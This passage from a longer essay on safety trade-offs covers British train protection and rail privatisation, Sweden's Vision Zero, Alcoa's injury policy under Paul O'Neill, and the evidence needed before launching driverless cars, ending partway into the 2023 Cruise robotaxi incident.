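In his statement, Mawhinney also mentioned a project to make the existing warning system brake a train that approached a red signal too fast. This grew into the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which monitors trains only at selected places. Regulations made in summer 1999 required ATP where it was reasonably practicable and TPWS everywhere else by the end of 2003. The industry estimated that TPWS would remove more than 80% of the risk that ATP could prevent, according to Hansard (2002).

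TPWS was cheaper than ATP only in a limited sense, since Evans puts its cost at £550 million, more than the discounted estimate for ATP in 1994. Its benefits came to £99 million, less than a fifth of its cost. Nobody had to decide whether the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefits, because regulations required the railway to fit TPWS.

The table below compares the two systems with later proposals for full protection in Britain and with the American equivalent of ATP, called Positive Train Control. The first, second and fourth rows use Evans's figures, and the third uses Wolff's.

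| System | Cost, less avoided damage | Deaths prevented, or equivalent | Cost per death prevented | Official value of a death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATP, estimated in 1994 | £450 million | 32 | £14 million | £0.78 million |
| TPWS, estimated for 2002 | £510 million | 47 | £11 million | £1.25 million |
| Full protection, discussed around 2004 | At least £3.6 billion | Not given | Close to £100 million | A little over £1 million |
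| Positive Train Control, United States | $13.0 billion | 79 | $165 million | $6 million |

The British rows use different price levels and discount rates, so the gap between £14 million and £11 million means little. The figure jumps to £100 million because full protection still costs as much but prevents few additional deaths once TPWS has removed most of the danger.

### Southall and Ladbroke Grove

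In September 1997 an express on the Great Western line passed a red signal and hit a freight train at Southall, in west London, killing seven people. The express carried ATP equipment from the pilot scheme, but it was switched off. The scheme was not yet fully operational, and according to Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems*, only the crash gave the railway an incentive to complete it.

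Two years later, in October 1999, a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, a few miles up the same line, and hit an express head-on, killing 31 people. ATP would have prevented the collision. Days later, Evans told the BBC that the decision not to install it had still been correct, and the arithmetic supports him. ATP would have cost £750 million. At £2 million per death prevented, it would have had to prevent 375 deaths over its life to justify that cost, while Southall and Ladbroke Grove together killed 38 people.

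The history of the signal at Ladbroke Grove is harder to defend. According to the law firm Thompsons, drivers had passed it at red eight times in roughly the previous five years. Under HSE's guidance, a measure too expensive for a whole system may still be reasonably practicable at a particularly dangerous location, and Mawhinney had promised in 1995 to look for such places. Fixing one signal would not have required paying for a national programme.

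Lord Cullen and Professor John Uff reported in March 2001 on their joint inquiry into train protection. They found little evidence of long-term planning in the decisions of the previous twenty years. They endorsed TPWS for the network (Hansard, 2001), but according to Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain*, they also wanted a legal requirement for full protection by 2008 on every route where trains exceed 160 km/h. *Train Protection*, a review commissioned by HSE, concluded that the railway should not install the European version of ATP to that timetable, although it also found serious errors in the industry's economic case. By 2009 Britain had ATP on 4.2% of its track, compared with 47% in France and 90% in Germany.

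The cheaper system, TPWS, seems to have been enough so far. Evans found no fatal accident of the kind ATP prevents between the fitting of TPWS and early 2012. Evans (2020), in *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways*, counted twelve consecutive calendar years up to 2019 without a fatal collision, derailment or overrun of any kind. Such accidents were already rare and becoming rarer, so TPWS cannot fully explain their absence.

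### Did privatisation make the railway less safe?

The government began breaking up British Rail in 1994. A private company, Railtrack, took over the track and signals, other companies ran the trains, and contractors did the maintenance. Many people blamed the profit motive for the crashes that followed. The theory of the firm gives some support to this view, because a private owner keeps whatever it saves on maintenance, while passengers bear much of the harm when trains crash.

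Evans tested the belief by fitting a trend to fatal accidents per train-kilometre from 1967 to 1993 and extending it over the next ten years. This is a demanding baseline, because British Rail's train accident rate had been falling by about 5% a year. The trend predicted 10.8 fatal collisions, derailments and overruns between 1994 and 2003, and there were 9. It predicted 319 fatal accidents to individuals, such as track workers or passengers struck by trains, and there were 209.

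Evans (2007) concludes in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* that there is no evidence that privatisation made safety worse. In the later paper he calls the results strong evidence that it did not. That is fair for accidents to individuals, where the shortfall of 110 against the trend is more than four times its standard error. But it is too strong for train crashes, where the shortfall is 1.8 with a standard error of 5.0. Those figures are compatible with privatisation having caused or prevented several fatal crashes. The Ladbroke Grove collision made the number of people killed in crashes higher than the trend predicted, but Evans sees no reason to attribute its severity to privatisation.

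Press coverage blurred the distinction. BBC News' *Rail 'safer' after privatisation* (2007) reported his estimate that about 150 people who might have been expected to die "in crashes" had survived, although the clear improvement was in other kinds of accident. The same article quotes the railway writer Christian Wolmar, who replied that privatisation had contributed to crashes, including the one at Hatfield.

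The Hatfield crash is the critics' strongest example. In October 2000 a rail shattered under an express train north of London and four people died. Railtrack had contracted out the line's maintenance to Balfour Beatty. The rail was badly cracked, and its replacement had been lying beside the track for months. The official investigation found that Balfour Beatty had failed to manage the inspection and maintenance of the rail, and that Railtrack had failed to manage Balfour Beatty. A court later fined Balfour Beatty and Railtrack's successor, Network Rail, for safety offences. Evans lists unclear responsibilities and safety information lost between organisations among the dangers of breaking up a railway, and Hatfield looks like an example of both.

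Wolmar and Evans can both be right, because the new structure could have caused Hatfield while the railway as a whole kept improving, perhaps for reasons unrelated to its ownership. Evans does not claim that privatisation made the railway safer. He found a similar pattern after Japan privatised its national railway in 1987, with 331 train accidents against an expected 452. That count includes accidents in which nobody died, so it is a better test of whether crashes became more frequent, though Japan's railway was structured differently.

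### Fear, blame and shame

A government seems to contradict itself when it publishes a value for preventing a death and then spends about nine times as much to prevent one. Evans attributes this partly to an old belief among railway people that every preventable accident should be prevented, which Sweden adopted in a similar form for its roads as Vision Zero. Under this belief, anyone who declines to buy a device that would stop a type of crash becomes responsible for the next one, whatever the device costs.

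Wolff thinks standard risk analysis, which multiplies how bad an outcome is by how likely it is, leaves out what caused the danger. He compares two derailments, one caused by poor track maintenance and the other by a car that bursts a tyre and skids through a fence onto the line. Both may be equally likely and kill the same number of people, but people will blame the railway for the first and demand more spending to prevent it, while they may sympathise with the railway over the second. Fear matters too, and it may not match the statistics. When researchers asked about 1,000 people how many passengers die in British rail accidents each year, the average answer, excluding extreme ones, was 99, while the true figure was about six.

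Wolff uses shame to explain the behaviour of firms and officials as well as the public. Managers know that accidents will happen somewhere, but don't want them to happen "on my watch". A regulator wants few deaths in the industry it regulates, and cannot tell a railway to give its safety budget to a hospital. Citizens may feel ashamed to live in a rich country where trains still collide because a driver missed a light. If safety spending is partly meant to relieve these feelings, spending £11 million to prevent a death is not necessarily irrational. Wolff says that critics who call the spending irrational have assumed that saving lives is its only aim, but he does not say that relieving these feelings should be one too.

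The survey evidence gives him only partial support. A research team working for several government departments found that people put much the same value on preventing a death on the railways as on the roads, even in the aftermath of the Ladbroke Grove crash. Three separate studies found no reason to value deaths in large accidents more highly than others, although HSE states in its guidance that society minds one accident killing ten people more than ten accidents killing one each. The third study did take blame into account, recommending a value 60% lower for adults who had behaved irresponsibly, such as trespassers. The demand for extra spending after a crash seems to come more from newspapers, ministers and regulators than from what passengers would choose if somebody explained the trade-off.

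Critics of the spending reply that the money could have prevented more deaths elsewhere. TPWS cost £510 million after allowing for avoided damage, and prevented the equivalent of 47 deaths. The official value of £1.25 million was also roughly the most that the government would pay to prevent a death on the roads. If enough road schemes had been available at that price, the same money would have prevented about 408 deaths, 361 more than TPWS did. Wolff reports a similar estimate that the hundreds of millions of pounds spent on rail safety might have prevented some ten times as many deaths on the roads, where about 3,500 people were dying each year.

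The calculation assumes that the money spent on TPWS could have gone to road safety instead. A private train company that saves on brakes will not spend the savings on road junctions. But Evans thinks that taxpayers probably paid for most of TPWS through subsidies, so ministers could have spent that money on something else. They might not have chosen road safety, and the 361 deaths are better understood as the number the money could have prevented than as deaths caused by TPWS.

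Rail safety measures can also cause deaths by leading passengers to travel by car instead. After Hatfield, Railtrack imposed speed limits across the network while it checked for similar cracks, and the timetable collapsed. Wolff repeats an estimate that as many as five extra people died on the roads in the first month, more than the derailment had killed, though he could not trace where the figure came from. Higher fares seem to do less harm than disruption. Evans and a colleague studied a system like ATP, paid for through higher fares, and found that some passengers would switch to driving but that the effect on total deaths would be small.

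Officials eventually brought the published railway value back into line with the road value. HSE had used £2.65 million per death when it assessed TPWS. By July 2002, according to Hansard (2002), it no longer encouraged anyone to use more than the road figure of £1.14 million, and cited the surveys and expert evidence given to the Ladbroke Grove inquiry. The railway was already fitting TPWS by then, and the regulations required it to finish.

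## Sweden's Vision Zero and Alcoa: refusing to trade safety for other gains

British ministers and railway managers argued about how far safety spending should exceed the official value of a life. In October 1997 the Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero, a road safety policy that rejects weighing lives against other benefits at all. Paul O'Neill, who became chief executive of the American aluminium company Alcoa in 1987, took much the same position on workplace injuries. Both are examples of non-negotiable safety, the view that a firm or government must meet a set level of safety whatever it costs and may not trade it for other benefits.

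### Speeds that a body can survive

Vision Zero aims to eventually eliminate deaths and serious injuries from road traffic. Tingvall and Haworth (1999) state its ethical rule in *Vision Zero*: "Life and health can never be exchanged for other benefits within the society." Claes Tingvall, who worked for the Swedish road administration, was one of the policy's main architects. A conventional planner choosing a speed limit weighs the time drivers save against the number of people who will die. Under Vision Zero, the planner sets the limit no higher than the speed at which people can survive a crash on that road.

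A serious injury here means one from which the victim does not recover within a certain time. The policy mostly disregards minor injuries and dented cars because it is based on the assumption that people will always make mistakes and crash. A junction can count as safe even if it has more crashes than before, provided none of them causes lasting harm. Roundabouts are the usual example, since drivers collide there more often than at traffic lights but at lower speeds.

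In *The Vision Zero and its Consequences*, Belin, Johansson and colleagues (1997) base the design of the whole road system on the force that a human body can tolerate. Tingvall and Haworth derive long-term speed limits from this tolerance, assuming that cars are well designed and everyone wears a seat belt.

| Type of road | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| Cars and pedestrians can collide | 30 km/h |
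| Cars can hit each other side-on at junctions | 50 km/h |
| Cars can meet head-on | 70 km/h |
| Neither side-on nor head-on crashes are possible | 100 km/h or more |

A government that wants faster traffic has to rebuild the road first. If engineers put a barrier between the two directions of a rural road and remove the level junctions, the limit can rise from 70 km/h to 100 or more. Sweden has installed steel-cable barriers down the middle of many rural roads. Swedish evaluations have generally found that deaths then fall by about three-quarters or more, although drivers often hit the barrier.

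Vision Zero also makes the people who design roads and vehicles ultimately responsible for how safe the system is. Swedish traffic law had told road users to take care and placed no matching duty on designers. Road users must still follow the rules, but if they fail to, through ignorance, unwillingness or inability, designers must take further steps to prevent deaths and serious injuries. Tingvall and Haworth want cars that ensure the driver is sober, belted and within the speed limit, which would make carmakers responsible for behaviour they used to blame on their customers.

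This responsibility has remained mostly moral. In *Vision Zero*, Belin and Tillgren trace the attempt between 1997 and 2009 to make it a formal legal duty. The attempt ran into conflicts of interest and did not produce a law. In a later account, *Vision zero: How it all started*, Tingvall suggests that a "duty of care" law may still be necessary.

Supporters say that Vision Zero only holds roads to the standard that people already expect elsewhere. The Swedish Transport Administration's *This is Vision Zero* states that in workplaces and on trains, ships and aircraft, people take it for granted that accidents should kill nobody. In the early 1990s, 5.8 Swedish car drivers died per billion kilometres, against 0.07 deaths for train travel and zero for commercial flights. Part of the gap exists because professionals operate trains and aircraft. The British government refused to fit automatic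 train protection everywhere, which suggests that the goal of zero deaths was not taken for granted even on railways.

### Fewer deaths and missed targets

About 540 people died on Swedish roads in 1997. By 2025 the number had fallen 62% to 203, the lowest on record, according to the official statistics in Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026). Sweden also had the EU's lowest road death rate that year, at 19 per million people, according to The Brussels Times' *EU road deaths fell 3% in 2025 but stark gaps remain* (2026). The EU average was about 43.

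It is hard to say how much of this Sweden owes to Vision Zero. Deaths had already dropped from 904 in 1989 to 572 in 1995, about 7% a year, which Belin and colleagues attribute mainly to traffic that had stopped growing and to fewer young drivers. In the first eight years after parliament adopted the policy, deaths fell by only about 2.5% a year. Trafikverket credits better roads and safer cars for the long decline in deaths among car occupants, but safer cars also reached countries without a Vision Zero. The median barriers are the clearest link between the policy and the decline, because they follow directly from the rule about head-on crashes.

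Sweden has also missed targets. The first was to halve deaths to 270 by 2007, but 440 people died in 2005 and Sweden missed the deadline. By 2019 it was close to the next target, 220 deaths by 2020, but progress since then has been slow. 2024 was the sixth year in a row with fewer than 230 deaths, according to Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2024* (2025). The current targets are to halve deaths by 2030 from the 2017–2019 average and to cut serious injuries by a quarter, according to Trafikanalys' *Uppföljning av de transportpolitiska målen 2026* (2026). Trafikverket expects the 2030 targets to be hard to reach. Serious injuries are rising among cyclists, and the most common cause of serious injury in the road environment is pedestrian falls, which speed limits don't prevent.

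### "You do it today"

Alcoa smelts and shapes aluminium, so its workers handle molten metal and heavy machinery. In Carnegie Council's *The Power of Safety* (2012), Bill O'Rourke, who later ran health and safety there, says that the company had appointed a safety chief, issued a policy signed by its top twelve officers and trained everyone. None of this improved safety much. Still, when O'Neill arrived in 1987, Alcoa's record was already about the best in manufacturing. For every 100 workers, it had 1.86 injuries a year serious enough to keep someone off work the next day.

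"Safety is not a priority at Alcoa, it is a precondition," O'Neill said in a 2001 speech reported in ISHN's *How many CEOs have you heard say that?*. Priorities compete for money, and a manager can demote one in a bad quarter. Alcoa staff who found a hazard were supposed to fix it that day rather than put it in next year's budget. EHS Today's *NSC 2013* (2013) recounts how O'Neill gave workers at a Tennessee plant his home phone number. A few weeks later, one of them called late at night to say a conveyor had broken and he and his colleagues were carrying 600-pound ingots past the gap. O'Neill phoned the plant manager, who called back at about four in the morning to say the conveyor was fixed.

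After a serious injury anywhere in the world, the plant manager had 24 hours to tell O'Neill who was hurt, why, and what the plant had done about it. Plants posted the causes and remedies for others to learn from, along with the injured workers' names. The company's lawyers feared that the names would invite lawsuits, and O'Neill promised to pay any damages himself. When an 18-year-old died after climbing over a barrier to free a jammed machine, in view of two supervisors, O'Neill told a roomful of executives, "We killed him." Health and safety audits had the same standing as financial ones. A manager whose plant failed one had to explain it to the board, and O'Rourke says that a second failure led to the manager being replaced.

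By February 2001, shortly after O'Neill left, the rate had fallen by more than 90%, to 0.14. EHS Today gives 0.23 for the end of his tenure, a fall of almost 90%.

Some of that improvement may come from underreporting. A manager who has to phone the chief executive about every lost workday has a strong reason not to record one, and at least two managers did conceal injuries. One head of a business unit failed to report that carbon monoxide had overcome about 170 people at a plant in Mexico. O'Neill found out when a Benedictine nun confronted him at a shareholders' meeting, and he publicly dismissed the man, whose unit was Alcoa's most profitable. About ten years later, under another chief executive, investigators found 52 unreported incidents at an Australian plant, and its general manager also lost his job. However, only four of the 52 were serious enough for the official injury count, and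 other changes pushed the figures up, since Alcoa counted contractors as well as employees and applied American reporting rules in every country.

There is no comparison company, and nearly all the accounts come from O'Neill, former colleagues or admirers. Alcoa also bought and sold many plants in those years, so the 1987 and 2001 figures cover different sets of workplaces. But the earlier policy and training had achieved little, and the rate kept falling under O'Neill's successors, to 0.085 in 2013. The most likely explanation is that the daily reporting, audits and dismissals caused much of the decline. The figures mostly concern injuries to one person at a time. They are much less useful for judging the risk of rare disasters, since a plant with dry floors and careful welders can still be at risk of an explosion.

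Safety plausibly helped make Alcoa richer, but O'Neill's admirers often give it too much credit. David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, argues in MIT Sloan Management Review (2024) that managers aiming for zero injuries had to understand and tightly control how they made things, which lowered costs and raised quality. Those gains hardly explain why Alcoa's market value rose from $3 billion in 1986 to $27.5 billion in 2000. The company also bought large competitors in that period, and share prices in general climbed steeply.

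An episode in El Campo, Texas, is a better test, because safety there brought in no money. Alcoa had acquired a closed factory in the town, and its engineers found trichloroethylene, which can cause cancer, in the groundwater nearby. The law gave Alcoa 60 days to report the finding, and the company lawyer advised doing nothing, since acting might look like an admission of liability. The next morning Alcoa's engineers went door to door with bottled water for 125 families, and they later fitted filters to the wells. The families sued anyway, and nobody ever established where the chemical came from. The response cost about $1 million, a small sum for a company of Alcoa's size, so the case shows that Alcoa was willing to lose money on safety but not how much.

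### Four arguments for refusing the trade

A firm needs no special rule to adopt precautions that pay for themselves. A rule that safety is non-negotiable matters when a precaution costs more than it brings in, and defenders of the rule make four main arguments for keeping it in such cases.

One reason to refuse to trade safety for other gains is that the victims never agreed to the trade. In Swedish figures from the 1990s, pedestrians died at a rate of 44.6 per billion kilometres, nearly eight times the rate for car drivers. When a council raises a speed limit, drivers save time and pedestrians bear much of the danger. Elvebakk (2005), in *Ethics and transport safety policy*, questions whether Vision Zero is ethically superior, and compares driving to skiing or swimming, which people choose knowing that they might die. The comparison fits someone driving for pleasure better than someone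 who has to cross a main road to get to work.

The argument is weaker where the same people take the risk and share the benefit, because they may sensibly accept a small danger for a faster journey. It is strongest against a firm that keeps the profit while outsiders bear the harm. Kay makes a related point about Ford's memo on fuel leaks, arguing that lives and costs have to be balanced somewhere, but that Ford, a private business, had claimed an authority "which only a political process can make legitimate".

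Another argument holds that human life and money have no common measure. T. W. Lockhart, in a passage quoted in the materials for Nancy Leveson's MIT course *System Safety* (2016), calls this the Incommensurability Principle and traces it to Immanuel Kant, who held that people have a worth that objects lack and that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. Many people find this persuasive, but it is hard to apply to a road budget. In the same memorandum that sets out Vision Zero, Belin and colleagues value preventing a road death at 12.9 million kronor and say that planners can use the figure in investment calculations. Sweden's overall transport goal still includes economic efficiency.

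This may be less hypocritical than it looks. A road agency with a fixed budget can rank its projects by deaths prevented per krona, which compares lives only with other lives. It needs to put a price on a life only when the size of the budget is in question. But someone has to set the budget, and a parliament that votes for a finite sum has limited what it will spend to save a life, even if it never states the figure.

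A more practical argument is that a firm that never lets cost decide has no reason to bias its estimates. Suppose a precaution costs $6 million and prevents harm worth $10 million. A team in a hurry to launch lowers its estimate of the chance of an accident by 30% and raises its estimate of the cost by 20%. The estimated benefit is now $7 million and the estimated cost $7.2 million, so the precaution fails the test, and neither adjustment would look dishonest to an outsider. The safety staff interviewed in five British industries knew that analysts could do this.

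A firm that bans trade-offs still has a reason to distort other figures, such as injury counts. Alcoa's managers in Mexico and Australia could not argue that an injury was too expensive to prevent, so they left injuries out of the record. Alcoa responded by sending auditors and dismissing people. A firm that allows trade-offs could similarly have outsiders check its estimates. Bias is therefore a good argument for independent scrutiny, but only a moderate one for banning trade-offs.

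The strongest of the four, at least for a company with rivals, is that a fixed rule holds up better under pressure than case-by-case judgement. The cost of a delay is certain and immediate, whereas the added risk from any single exception is small. But fifty exceptions that each add a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster together add nearly 5%, even though each may have looked reasonable at the time. Under a fixed rule, people don't have to argue each case, so the Tennessee plant manager did not have to show that mending a conveyor at night was worth the overtime.

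Refusing to trade safety for other gains works only if the rule is specific and someone enforces it. "Report within 24 hours" and "30 km/h where people cross" leave much less room for interpretation than a goal with no date.

### Is zero a sensible goal?

One obvious objection to Vision Zero is that no country will ever reach zero road deaths. *How dreams can become reality*, Trafikverket's twenty-year retrospective, says that critics who called the goal an empty utopia were badly wrong. But progress does not prove that zero is reachable, and Sweden still had 203 road deaths in 2025.

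A better reply is that a goal can be useful without being reachable. Rosencrantz (2006), in *Rational policy goals*, uses four tests to judge whether Vision Zero can guide action: the goal should be precise, progress towards it should be measurable, people should be able to get closer to it, and it should motivate them to try. Vision Zero does best on getting closer, since there are always more junctions to rebuild. It does worse on precision because it has no deadline, so a government that misses an interim target can set an easier one. Progress is also unclear when deaths fall but serious injuries do not, as had happened by 2005. Rosencrantz leaves open whether such a distant goal motivates people, but concludes that Vision Zero passes all four tests at least minimally. Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson (2007), in *Vision Zero – Is it irrational?*, reach the same conclusion after reviewing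 ten years of criticism.

This defence is limited, because a goal can guide action well and still lead people to spend too much on it. The Swedish government also does not act as if safety outranked everything, since it kept the roads open in 1997. In practice, supporters of Vision Zero treat each compromise as temporary, to be removed when money or technology allows. Police forces take a similar approach to murder, which they never eliminate, though nobody asks them to aim for an economically efficient number.

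### Lives lost elsewhere

Rune Elvik, a Norwegian road safety researcher, raised a harder objection in *Can injury prevention efforts go too far?* (1999). He estimated that a hypothetical programme to carry out Vision Zero in Norway would cut road deaths from about 300 a year to 90. But it would also make Norwegians poorer, and poorer people tend to die younger. Assuming one extra death for every 25 million kroner of lost income, he calculated that the programme would cause 1,355 deaths a year while preventing 210.

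The 25 million was the lowest of Elvik's estimates, and the highest was 317 million. The calculation implies a loss of about 34 billion kroner a year, which at the highest estimate would cause about 107 deaths. The programme would then save roughly 100 lives a year overall. His range of estimates is therefore consistent with either a net gain or a net loss of life. He claimed only that one could not rule out a net loss, and acknowledged that no study had fully shown that lower income causes the extra deaths.

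Even without those deaths, the programme would cost about 160 million kroner, or more than $20 million, for each road death it prevented. Hospitals or other road schemes could probably save more people with the money. Critics said the same of British train protection, at about £11 million per death prevented. This matters even to someone who refuses to put a monetary value on life, because the people who could have been saved elsewhere matter just as much.

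Elvik also argued that anyone who wants to minimise deaths above all else should accept a "survival lottery", in which the state kills people chosen at random and uses their organs to save several others. This argument is less convincing, because Tingvall's rule forbids exchanging life for other benefits, and a supporter can read it as a limit on what designers may do to people, which would rule out the lottery.

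In *The economics of road safety*, Elvik (2008) offers a more useful comparison, based on an analysis he helped carry out for Sweden in 2000. The analysis estimated how many people would die on Swedish roads in 2012 under different policies.

| Policy | Expected deaths in 2012 |
|---|---|
| No new safety measures | 613 |
| Continue the policy of 2000 | 528 |
| Only measures whose benefits exceed their costs | 316 |
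| Vision Zero strategy | 230 |
| Every measure used as far as possible | 180 |

The cost-benefit policy needed no more money than Sweden was already spending. Followers of Elvik and of Tingvall should therefore have agreed on most measures, since either approach would have prevented more than 200 of the 528 deaths. They disagreed about whether to prevent 86 more, which would have required measures that cost more than their official benefits. About 285 people died in 2012, which was between the estimates for the two approaches. Some of the decline came from drivers buying safer cars, so the result does not show which approach Swedish officials were really following.

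### Slogans and floors

Kay complains that "safety first" is empty rhetoric, and the engineer Philip Koopman says the same about driverless-car companies. The complaint fits Alcoa before 1987 fairly well. The company had the safety policy and the signatures, but injuries barely changed. After 1987 its employees could point to decisions that put safety ahead of profit, including the dismissal of the man who ran the most profitable unit. If nobody can name a launch that a firm delayed or a product it withdrew at real cost, its claim to put safety first probably means little.

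A milder position avoids several of these objections. The firm sets a minimum level of safety that no saving or benefit can justify going below, and weighs costs against benefits above that level. The minimum can be set within reach, so nobody has to pretend that a target of zero is achievable. This limits the waste that worried Elvik, because any spending beyond the minimum must be justified by its benefits. It also keeps most of the stricter rule's resistance to pressure, because a manager facing a deadline cannot renegotiate the minimum.

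American law on workplace hazards once took a related form. In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled on limits for cotton dust, which damages textile workers' lungs. According to a report in *Science*, quoted in Leveson's course, the court held that the safety agency must put workers' health above any comparison of costs and benefits, but could not demand the impossible or bankrupt an entire industry. A firm therefore could not object that a precaution was poor value, but cost could still limit the protection if the industry as a whole could not afford it.

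It is hard to decide how high to set a minimum level of safety. Britain's upper limits on individual risk set such a minimum, and the regulator admits that they rarely constrain firms. A minimum set too high has all the problems of a target of zero. Whoever chooses a level in between still trades safety against cost, though only once, in advance and for everyone. If Kay is right about authority, a public body should make that choice, because a firm that sets its own minimum can also lower it when a competitor gets ahead.

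## Driverless cars: how safe to be before launch

A minimum level of safety is of little use if nobody can tell whether a product meets it, and a company about to launch a driverless car has this problem. It can launch once the car seems slightly safer than a human driver, or wait until the car is much safer. But most of the evidence of the car's safety comes from driving it on public roads, among people who never agreed to take part.

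The companies furthest along with driverless cars run robotaxis, which are taxis driven by software. During testing, they usually pay a safety driver to sit behind the wheel and take over when something goes wrong. The hardest decision is when to remove the safety driver.

### The case for going early

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, modelled road deaths under two policies. One allowed driverless cars onto the market when they were 10% safer than the average human driver. The other kept them off until they were 75% or 90% safer. They varied their assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve. They report, in a passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, that the early launch saved more lives in the long term under every combination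 they explored, and in the short term under nearly all. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* estimates that launching early could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

A simplified version shows where such a saving could come from. Suppose human drivers kill 35,000 people a year, and driverless cars would do a fifth of the driving. Cars that are 10% safer than human drivers would prevent 700 deaths a year, and cars that are 90% safer would prevent 6,300. A company that launches the 10% safer car now learns from real traffic and reaches 90% in ten years, while a company that waits to launch until its car is 90% safer needs fifteen. Compared with waiting, the early launch saves 7,000 lives in the first ten years and another 31,500 in the next five, so about four-fifths of the benefit comes from faster learning.

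In this version, an early launch would save more lives than a later one even if the first cars were 10% more dangerous than human drivers. It would cause 7,000 extra deaths at first and then prevent 31,500. Few people would accept that trade, and it depends on whether driving in traffic really makes the better car arrive sooner. A few bad crashes could also set the technology back by turning the public against it.

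### 275 million miles without a death

The early-launch policy also assumes that somebody knows the car is 10% safer. Kalra and another RAND researcher, Susan Paddock, had shown in 2016 how hard that is to establish. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. If a fleet has a death rate of *r* per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is about *e*^(−*rn*). At the human rate, that chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, or *n* is about 275 million miles. A company whose cars have driven that far without a death can therefore say with 95% confidence that they are no worse than human drivers. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* also gives the figure of 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far.

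Even a good car will probably fail this test, as the same formula shows.

| True death rate of the fleet | Expected deaths in 275 million miles | Chance of no deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 3.0 | 5% |
| 10% lower | 2.7 | 7% |
| 50% lower | 1.5 | 22% |
| 90% lower | 0.3 | 74% |

A company whose cars are twice as safe as human drivers has about a one-in-five chance of completing the required miles without a death. After one death, it needs about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

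Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes longer still. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, cites a RAND estimate that it would take 5 billion miles of driving to demonstrate a 20% improvement. Human drivers would cause about 55 deaths over that distance, and the safer cars about 44. Chance can easily shift a count of 44 by six or seven, so a gap of 11 is only just convincing. Young criticises RAND and two companies for basing such estimates on the Gaussian bell curve. The curve fits poorly when the expected number of deaths is close to zero, but the error is small when that number is around 50.

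When RAND published the calculation, no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to Automotive Fleet. The researchers warned that it might be impossible to establish the cars' reliability with certainty before the public used them. Test miles with a safety driver are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because the driver prevents some of the crashes that would otherwise have happened.

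Companies can judge how safe a car is sooner by counting injuries, which are far more common than deaths. But a car with a low injury rate could still have an unusual fault that kills people, and nobody can rule that out from injury counts alone.

### What a good average can hide

Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks the argument for early launch too often serves as an excuse for cutting corners. He accepts that it would be hard to justify holding back a car already 100 times safer than a human driver. He is concerned about cars that are about as safe as human drivers, with a lot of uncertainty either way. In *Safety Is Not Their First Priority*, he argues that a small improvement in average safety would not make such a car acceptable.

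One of his reasons is that an average does not show who gets hurt. Suppose a robotaxi service prevents ten deaths among passengers and causes eight among pedestrians. Total deaths fall by two, but the service makes its customers safer by putting people who cannot afford it in more danger. A similar objection applies to raising a speed limit where people have to cross the road on foot.

An average can also hide careless driving. A motorist who runs a red light and kills someone cannot use twenty years of safe driving as a defence, because the legal test is whether the driver took care on that occasion. Koopman expects the public to judge robotaxis the same way, asking after each crash whether a competent person would have done better. Some failures, such as a robotaxi blocking a fire station's driveway, never appear in injury statistics.

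He also objects to companies claiming to save lives before they have the evidence. In 2016 any such claim about deaths was a forecast, because the cars had driven less than 2% of the distance over which human drivers average one death. The cars' safety is an assumption in RAND's model, so the model's results don't answer this objection.

### The money runs out first

Koopman's *The effect of AV company business models on safety* (2022) explains why a company might launch before it knows whether its cars are safe enough. Venture capital can commit a developer to a timetable of about five years, which has proved far too short. To raise more money, the company has to show progress, and the most visible sign of progress is a car with nobody behind the wheel. Founders who plan to sell the company or float it on the stock market have even less reason to spend on safety, because someone else will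 have to deal with any later crash.

Suppose a start-up runs 200 test cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year. In five years they drive 50 million miles, less than a fifth of the distance the RAND test requires. The owners expect to make $1 billion if the cars go driverless this year, and nothing if the cash runs out first. If an early launch has a 10% chance of ending in a fatal crash that closes the company, they still expect to make $900 million by launching. Waiting would be the better choice for them only if they thought such a crash was almost certain.

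Companies with long-term plans have more reason to be careful, and the four developers below all had more backing than a typical start-up. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, did not offer the public driverless rides until 2020. The two developers that stopped had both been in more of a hurry, but four companies are too few to show that those with patient owners make safer cars.

### Uber: one operator and no safety plan

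In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates major crashes, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict where she was going. Uber had also not designed it to expect pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

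The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled this whenever its software was driving, to stop the two systems from interfering with each other. Uber had also programmed its software to wait one second before braking hard, because false alarms were making the cars brake. That left the safety operator as the main protection against a mistake by the software, and she was looking at her phone. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

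The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, supervising its operators weakly and failing to address the boredom of watching a machine that usually works. The company's self-driving division had no safety plan and no manager dedicated to safety. Each decision probably had a sensible explanation, but together they left one bored operator to prevent every crash, and nobody was responsible for noticing this.

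Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, after Uber had sold the division, and received three years' probation. Uber's legal penalty for the crash was much lighter than its employee's.

### Cruise: what the regulators were not told

In June 2023, Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled, said on its safety page that "Safety never takes a backseat". Koopman quotes the slogan in his complaint about the industry's language.

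That October a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

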